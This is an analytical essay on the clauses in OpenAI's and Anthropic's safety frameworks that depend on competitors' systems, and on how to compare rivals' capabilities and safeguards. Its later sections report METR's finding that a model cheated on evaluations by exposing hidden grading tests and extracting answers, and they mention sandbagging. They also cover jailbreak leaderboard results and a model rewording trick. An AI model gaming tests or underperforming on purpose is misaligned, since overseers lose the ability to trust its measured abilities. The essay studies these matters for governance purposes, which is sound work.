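# Judging whether a competitor's AI system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards

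## What the clauses say and which facts they depend on

A competitor-conditional clause is a passage in an AI developer's safety policy that makes the developer's obligations depend on what a competitor does. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its own safeguards if a rival builds a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones. Anthropic used to reserve a similar right. Since February 2026 it has instead promised to delay its work in certain cases, which also depend on what its rivals have built or will soon build. Both companies therefore need facts about systems that they did not build and mostly cannot inspect.

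Such a policy is usually called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed. The companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily, though lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties required safeguards to dangerous abilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which stronger safeguards are required. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example,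 it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For a Critical model, the duty to have such safeguards begins during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

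Safeguards are protective measures. Those that hinder misuse include trained refusals, monitoring of user activity, and limits on who gets access. Others keep the model from doing harm on its own. Security controls protect the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it elsewhere.

### Why a competitor comes into it

Baseline risk is the risk of severe harm that already exists because of other developers' systems. Marginal risk is what one developer's system adds to it. As an invented example, suppose a model without safeguards would create a yearly chance of 10 in 1,000 of a catastrophic attack, and safeguards cut this to 1 in 1,000. The safeguards lower that chance by 9 in 1,000 as long as no other model offers attackers the same help. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one. The yearly chance is now about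 10 in 1,000 whatever the first developer does, so its safeguards prevent very little. The rival's release has greatly raised the baseline risk and reduced the first developer's marginal risk.

(The sum works only where attackers can swap one model for the other. A model that does harm of its own accord is an extra danger, however many others there are.)

OpenAI defends its clause with much the same arithmetic, arguing that a rival's poorly protected system could raise the baseline and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer stops to build protections while the others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It concedes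 that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but add that if only common rules can solve it, Anthropic ought by its own logic to push harder for regulation.

### OpenAI's clause

The clause is section 4.3 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, of April 15, 2025. OpenAI recognises there that another frontier developer (one working at the leading edge of AI ability) might "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability, and might do so without safeguards comparable to the ones OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has occurred, a phrase for which section 4.3 offers no test, it could adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area. Three conditions apply:

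- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

This permission is limited by domain, so a rival's cyber system does not allow OpenAI to relax its biology safeguards. But section 4.3 sets no fixed minimum. The last condition requires only that OpenAI's safeguards be more protective than the rival's, so almost any protection would satisfy it if the rival had none. That leaves the first condition as the main constraint, and by the arithmetic above, it becomes easier to meet the more reckless the rival is.

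*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, was published the same day and words the clause slightly differently. It refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can often get access to a released system and probe it, but an unreleased one may leave them little to examine. OpenAI holds that Critical systems need protection even during development, which is a reason to include unreleased ones, but including them extends the trigger (the set of facts that must hold before the clause applies) to cases that are very hard to check. In the announcement, OpenAI also undertakes to confirm first that "the risk landscape has actually changed". Under the framework, it has to confirm only that the scenario, which *could* raise the baseline risk, has occurred.

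OpenAI also considers competitors under section 4.2. When its internal group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release, it weighs, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models, drawing on "any public evidence" of their safeguards. Section 4.2 doesn't require rigorous confirmation, nor does it require OpenAI to stay safer than the competitor. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. As written, though, a competitor's weak safeguards could count in favour of an ordinary release without OpenAI invoking section 4.3.

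It is uncertain how long this wording will last. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In July, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework; Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* used the milder word "evolve". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the company's Astra model the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes sandboxing, alignment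 testing and monitoring but is not a new edition of the framework. No successor to version 2 was known by the end of that month. Section 4.3 therefore appears to stand for now, but it may not survive the rewrite.

Astra also shows a gap in the clause. In version 2, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models. It committed to halt further development until it had, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. There was therefore no list of OpenAI safeguards against which to compare those of a rival's Critical system. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, which may provide a basis for comparison, but it is not part of the clause.

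OpenAI has argued for a different solution to the same problem. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, it proposed shared capability thresholds at the end of November 2026. Every leading developer that reached a threshold would have to demonstrate adequate protection before going further, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Under such a rule, a developer would have much less reason to want an exception that applies when rivals are careless.

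### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a very narrow exception that would not have covered ordinary competition. Williams and Freund quote it as allowing the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". This could arise, for example, if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that imminent global catastrophe was likely unless someone stopped it, and if AI itself would help in the defence.

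Version 2 greatly widened the exception and put it in a footnote. The footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers a case in which another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without measures equivalent to those Anthropic requires of itself, and that developer's actions therefore pose a serious risk for the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Version 2.1 (2025), from about six weeks earlier, has the same footnote word for word.

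The footnote is looser than OpenAI's clause at almost every point. It did not require the rival to have crossed the threshold already, and Anthropic did not commit to confirming anything rigorously or to staying safer than the rival. Anthropic also assumed that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which OpenAI treats as something to assess case by case. Williams and Freund call the footnote an escape clause and observe that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They also think that using it would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

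On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and would lower it only if competitors failed to adopt something similar. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and raises it if other companies raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Some promises hold regardless of what competitors do, including the promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

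The promises that depend on competitors are in Appendix A, which has three scenarios in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or looked set to, plausibly because of automation, and the trend pointed to further acceleration.

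The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when the company has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed to get one. Although the duty requires clear evidence to begin, it ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

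A second scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as best it can judge, and delay until it can. The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", does not require a highly capable model. It applies when one competitor has a protective measure significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost. In that case, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but not necessarily to delay.

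Neither promise to delay covers a single careless competitor close behind, the case that originally worried Anthropic. The competitor is too close for the lead scenario to apply and too careless for the scenario of careful rivals. Anthropic does write that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix leaves out, but this is a statement of intent, which is weaker than the commitments to delay.

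### Permission, delay and matching

The clauses have three effects. OpenAI's section 4.3 and Anthropic's old footnote allow the company to relax its safeguards. The lead scenario requires it to delay. General upleveling requires it to try to match a rival, and the scenario of careful rivals requires it to match them, delaying if necessary to do so.

| Clause | What must be true of competitors | Effect on the developer | If the facts stay unclear |
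|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 (2025) | One has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards in that area, on three conditions | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 footnote (2025) | One has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | May lower its required safeguards | The footnote sets no standard of proof |
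| Anthropic, version 3.4, in the lead (2026) | None will soon develop a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong safety argument | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, careful rivals (2026) | All that have or will soon have such a model can show that risk is contained | Must match or exceed them, and delay until it can | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, general upleveling (2026) | One has a significantly better measure at comparable cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to match |

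The two companies' current clauses differ in the last column. Under section 4.3, OpenAI must establish the facts before it relaxes any protections, so they stay in place if it lacks information. Anthropic's appendix creates a duty to delay only once Anthropic has the evidence, so Anthropic has no such duty while the evidence is missing. Anthropic writes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

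Anthropic's policy also still allows it to proceed because of competitors. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report assessing overall risk. In it, Anthropic may justify proceeding partly by marginal risk, even when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. It must then explain what it knows about how its models and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, and how that comparison entered its decision. This requires much the same facts as OpenAI's clause.

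### Four questions of fact

OpenAI's trigger breaks down into four questions:

1. Does the competitor have such a system?
2. Does the system cross the capability threshold?
3. Are its safeguards weaker than the ones OpenAI has committed to?
4. Has the baseline risk risen as a result?

Outsiders can easily confirm that a rival's AI system exists if it is on sale, but will find this hard if the rival uses it only internally.

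The High threshold is OpenAI's own. A competitor may use other categories and cut-offs, so its statement that a model is above or below its own thresholds does not settle whether the model is High in OpenAI's sense. The definition for self-improvement can hardly be applied to another company as written. A model is High in that category when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' own 2024 baseline. To apply this to a competitor, someone has to decide what would be equivalent for a different company with different staff. Anthropic's threshold for a highly capable model raises the same difficulty, since one of its two tests is whether the models could replace Anthropic's own researchers.

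Judging safeguards means comparing a rival's actual practice with OpenAI's commitments, which may differ from OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI also has to compare safeguards again after the trigger condition is met. To stay "more protective than the other AI developer", it has to know that its lowered safeguards are still the stronger ones and notice if the rival later improves.

Whether the baseline risk has risen is a separate question from the other three. A rival's system can exist, cross the threshold and have poor safeguards, yet change little, perhaps because few people can access it or because an earlier open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) already gave attackers the same help. On a strict reading, section 4.3 treats a rise in baseline risk as a possible consequence of the scenario that OpenAI doesn't have to confirm, whereas in the announcement that rise is what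 OpenAI has to confirm. In practice OpenAI can hardly skip the question, because it needs some estimate of the existing risk to judge how relaxing its own safeguards would affect the overall risk.

Anthropic's delay clauses depend on the same kinds of fact, but they require different answers about more companies. One well-documented rival is enough to satisfy OpenAI's trigger. For the lead scenario, Anthropic must be able to answer no to the first two questions for every competitor, both now and in the near future. For the scenario of careful rivals, it must know which competitors have a highly capable model or soon will, and judge that all of them have strong safety arguments.

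## When a competitor's system is comparable in capability

OpenAI's clause uses "comparable" to describe safeguards. For capability, it requires the rival's system to be High or Critical in one of OpenAI's three fields. A competitor's system is therefore comparable in capability if it crosses the same threshold in the same field when run with the tools, settings and extra training that an attacker (or, for self-improvement, a research team) could give it. The comparison is with the threshold, not with the developer's own best model. Whether a company leads or trails in most respects therefore doesn't determine whether it has a comparable system in biology.

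Two systems can cross the same threshold and still differ a lot, because a threshold is only a minimum. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, and GPT-6.2 Astra, its November successor, as Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, in which GPT-6 Astra got the target to run code of the attacker's choosing in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 53.5%.

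If a rival released a system at the older model's level without comparable safeguards, it would be a Critical system lacking such safeguards, as the clause requires. But attackers could not get the newer model's level of help from it, so the case for relaxing the newer model's safeguards would be weak. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should rule out relaxing them.

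### General scores and dangerous abilities

The usual rankings of AI models rely on general indices, which combine many tests into one number, so two models with the same score can have opposite strengths. Suppose an index is the simple average of four tests. Model A scores 90 in cybersecurity and 40 in biology, while Model B scores 40 in cybersecurity and 90 in biology. Both score 60 in mathematics and 60 in writing, so both average 62.5. If the danger threshold were 80 in each field, A would cross it only in cybersecurity and B only in biology.

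Real models with equal overall scores can also differ in specific capabilities. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the latter at a setting just short of its maximum, tie at 62 on the index of the firm Artificial Analysis. They also match on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. Yet Astra is well ahead on the GDPx benchmark, mostly because of science-heavy tasks. GDPx doesn't measure danger, but a lead in science could matter for a biology threshold, and it would not show up in either index.

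Dangerous abilities can also change independently of one another between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on OpenAI's browser test was 22 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the newer model's potential for biological misuse, found mixed changes in biology and no distinct step up. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, came within three points of GPT-6.2 Astra on the browser test, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that only Astra reaches High in self-improvement. Someone who knew Sol only as the cheaper, weaker model would probably have underrated it as a cyber threat.

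### The model and its tools

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that passes it tasks, stores its notes and connects it to tools. OpenAI says its tests should approximate all the capability an adversary could extract from a model, which means using the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. One of its two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". A model tested without tools can therefore score below the threshold even if it would cross it with them.

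A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same model a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, and with it the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

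| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. With the Standard harness, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort.

ARC Prize publishes both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness ranks companies fairly under equal conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. The higher figure is more relevant to a danger threshold, since attackers will choose the best set-up they can get.

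Mixing scores from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces one that spread widely, including in the outlet's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Weeks before, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features tripled Sol's score.

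If two settings can triple a model's score on puzzle games, a competitor's low score on a test of dangerous capabilities proves little until we know how hard the testers tried to raise it. The gaps may be a different size in biology or cybersecurity.

### What a rival can test from outside

If a competitor publishes its model's weights, another developer can examine the model almost as thoroughly as the company that built it. The developer can train away the refusals, attach its best tools and run private tests. OpenAI's framework lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as a step to add when testing a model whose weights will be public. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. A strong result can therefore show that an open-weight model crosses a threshold, but a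 weak result doesn't show that the model falls below it.

A closed model is much harder to test because the rival can reach it only through the public interface, where it refuses many dangerous questions. Suppose a tester puts 200 biology questions to such a model, and it refuses 150 and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly. Its true score could be anywhere from 20% (40 out of 200), if it would have failed every refused question, to 95% (190 out of 200), if it would have got them all right.

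Reporting 80%, the share correct among the answered questions, would be justified only if the model refused at random. It presumably refuses the most dangerous questions most often, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. With *n* questions, *c* correct answers and *r* refusals, the model's score without refusals would lie between *c*/*n* and (*c* + *r*)/*n*. The range is as wide as the share of refusals, here 75 percentage points.

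Whether that is good enough depends on the pass mark. If a score of 15% indicated High capability, the test would settle the matter, but it wouldn't if the mark were 60%. If the tester then rewords the refused questions and gets answers to 100 of them, 70 of them correct, the total is 110 correct with 50 refusals. The score then lies between 55% and 80%, which still doesn't show whether the system reaches 60%.

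The upper limit is also less certain than the lower one. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, among the risks it studies. If the model gave the ten wrong answers deliberately, its true score could be 100%. Better tools could also help it answer those ten correctly.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how little refusals reveal about ability. SecureBio tested several versions of the same trained model with different safeguards. One test measured whether the model would refuse requests about evading screening. An early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, as the versions with full public safeguards had all along. When a model refuses everything, the formula gives a range from 0% to 100%. A customer's test would have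 measured only the safeguards.

Judging two models through public access can even make the stronger one look weaker. According to Infobae, OpenAI tightened the default cyber restrictions on the GPT-6.2 models so much that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A competitor with an ordinary account could easily conclude that the newer models were weaker, even though OpenAI's internal test put them about 20 points ahead.

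Contracts may restrict outside testing as well. A provider's terms of use can forbid customers from bypassing its safeguards or using its service to build a competing product. Depending on the wording, a competitor's tests could break either rule. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, and thousands of test questions from a competitor's account could look like this. A developer that wanted to cite its own tests of a rival's system would have to check the terms in force when it ran them, because publishing the results could reveal that it had broken those terms.

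### What better access adds

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluator's position by access to the model, information about it, and time, which they combine into three levels. At the lowest, AL1, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read the answers, and knows very little else about it. AL2 gives the evaluator partial access to the model's workings and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access and comprehensive information. They warn that limited access can reduce the rigour of a test and confidence in its result.

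A competitor with a customer account is at AL1 at best, though it has no outside deadline, whereas SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered preliminary findings. An open-weight model fits the scheme less neatly, because the competitor has full access to the model itself but may know little about how its makers trained it or what tools they use with it.

More access to a model doesn't guarantee a clear answer about its capability. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case it hid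 code in a trial submission to expose the secret tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement.

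The choice affects comparisons between companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. At 270 hours, Sol would be ahead of both. The right count depends on the danger being assessed. Breaking into the test environment is poor evidence that a model can do AI research, but some evidence that it can find and exploit security flaws.

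METR still concluded that Sol did not reach Critical in self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Even with a safeguard-free copy of the model, METR needed some of the developer's own figures, which a competitor would be unlikely to get. Government testers face similar limits. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that the British AI Security Institute presents its cyber results as minimum capabilities. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error in the same test gave the models more access than intended.

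### Attempts at a common measure

One way around these difficulties would be to compare results that developers have already published. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system that organises such results and flags where they may not be comparable. The system can use only information that is public and in its own collection. It can also wrongly treat two different benchmarks as one, or split one benchmark into two. The paper also warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test, although the system measures only the documentation.

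Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on particular tasks. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The average of −log *p* over all tokens is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8.

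Such figures are hard to compare across companies because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. The 0.2 difference comes entirely from how the models split the text, and it is about as large as the difference between the two OpenAI figures. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges the related problem that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures. He hopes that more openness will produce transferable ways to compare models.

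He also concedes that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the progress that perplexity misses. He estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

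Even a perfect perplexity score would be a general measure, with the same weakness as the indices. It could help show that a rival was roughly level overall, but it could not distinguish a dangerous biology model from a dangerous hacking model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using it alongside other evaluations, but then the results of those evaluations would still have to be compared.

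### Why developers' own findings do not line up

A rival's announcement that its model had crossed a capability threshold would be the simplest evidence, but companies define their thresholds differently. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold in self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by a doubling of the pace of progress. If automation had tripled a company's pace compared with 2024, and the pace was still rising, its models would cross Anthropic's threshold but fail this OpenAI test.

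The definitions can also change. If OpenAI moves a threshold when it rewrites its framework, a competitor's model could become High, or stop being High, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Two companies with identical definitions could still reach different findings. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A group of the company's leaders then reviews the results and can ask for deeper study. The finding "reflects holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but another company's reviewers might have rated it only High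 based on the same results.

Competitors also cannot always repeat the tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published. This means a model cannot have seen the answers in training, but it also prevents a competitor from running the test on its own model and comparing scores. OpenAI could run the test on a competitor's closed model, but only by sending the unpublished material to that competitor's servers.

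### What a precautionary label proves

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a capability threshold before they know a model has crossed it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, have been unable to rule out harmful capabilities in their models. It adds that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. If so, careful companies will often label a model dangerous before anyone can show that it is.

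A precautionary High label is weaker evidence of a model's capability than a finding that the model has High capability. If a company applies the label unless its tests bring the probability of High capability below 10%, the label is consistent with any probability from 10% to 100%. A less cautious company that applied it only at 50% or above would leave some of the same models unlabelled, so the label depends on the company's caution as well as on the model.

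On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed that Astra did meet the threshold. A competitor with a clause like OpenAI's could not reasonably have treated the August statement as confirmation. The September statement was much stronger evidence, though it was still OpenAI's judgement under its own definition.

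The rivals that OpenAI's clause is about are also the least likely to apply such labels. A company that labels a model as a precaution usually does so to protect it. A careless company may not test for the danger at all, so the lack of a label isn't evidence of what its model can or can't do.

The same label could matter more under Anthropic's policy. If a rival announced that it could not rule out having a highly capable model, Anthropic could hardly claim to have the clear evidence that its lead scenario requires. That announcement would still fall well short of the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI's clause requires.

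## When a competitor's safeguards are comparable, and when a gap changes the risk

OpenAI's clause applies only if the rival lacks "comparable safeguards", which the Preparedness Framework does not define. The phrase could mean the same measures or the same level of protection, and safeguards can easily match in one sense but not the other. Two developers may both filter requests about pathogens, but one filter may stop nearly all the dangerous requests while the other stops few. Or one developer may train its model to refuse such requests while another supplies its model only to laboratories it has vetted, and the two measures may protect equally well against terrorists.

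OpenAI defines its own safeguard requirements by the protection they must provide, and lists specific measures only as examples. It has to establish a claim, such as that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, and one well-supported claim can be enough for a given route to harm. A competitor that lacks one of OpenAI's measures may therefore still protect its system just as well.

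On this reading, a competitor's safeguards are comparable if they leave about the same chance of severe harm, or less, by every route that OpenAI has committed to guard in that field. The three routes are misuse by customers, harm the model does of its own accord, and theft of the weights. For High models, OpenAI requires security against theft in every field, but safeguards against misuse only in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developer intended) only for large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity. So in self-improvement, a competitor with secure weights would have every safeguard OpenAI has promised, even if its model refused no requests.

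The framework gives no numbers for this standard, although OpenAI says it will set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without specifying how sure OpenAI must be that they do. Someone comparing the two companies could therefore find that a rival falls far short of the standard, but would have difficulty showing a slight shortfall.

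### Misuse by customers

OpenAI lists three claims that could show a model is safe from misuse. *Robustness* means users can't get dangerous help from the model, however hard they try. *Usage monitoring* means the company catches abusers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. *Trust-based access* means the people who get access won't use the model to cause such harm.

An outsider with an account can estimate how robust a model's safeguards are by sending it a set of dangerous requests, disguised or not, and counting how many it answers.

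Monitoring is much harder to see from outside. OpenAI's suggested measures include the share of abuse that its detectors catch, how quickly staff respond, and how long the company takes to fix a known weakness. Only the last is easy to track, because a tester who knows of a weakness can retry it daily until it stops working. If the company closes the tester's account, it evidently has some detection, but the tester doesn't know how many other abusers it misses.

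Vetting is about as hard to judge, because an outsider can read the application form but can't see whom the company turned away or whether a false identity would have got through. OpenAI suggests having testers try to open many accounts without being detected. A company can commission this test of its own vetting, but testing a competitor this way would mean deceiving it and probably breaking its terms of use.

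### Published comparisons of jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that it would normally refuse. The most useful comparison between developers comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) put four flagship models through the same tests, using 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known components and 500 guided by experts. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one domain.

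| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be sampling error. Timm and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

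The zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues don't claim that the two models are secure, and they didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

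That omission could greatly change a comparison. *aiXamine* (2026) scored slightly older models on three types of jailbreak, with 100 as the best score. On one fixed set of attacks, Grok 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 all looked comparable, with Grok 4.1 scoring 99.10 and GPT-5 scoring 98.82. Under an adaptive attack, Grok 4.1 fell to 38 and GPT-5 to 75, while Claude-4.5 still scored 96.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) also found a wide gap when it tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 2% to 28% of the time against Claude Opus 4, depending on the type of attack, and 89% to 96% of the time against Mistral Small. But Mistral Small is a small model and may not cross the capability threshold. Its willingness to answer is weak evidence that its answers would help anyone build a weapon.

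Systems from the same developer can also differ in how well they resist misuse. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.60% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.33% against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The comparison therefore has to use the particular system that crosses the threshold.

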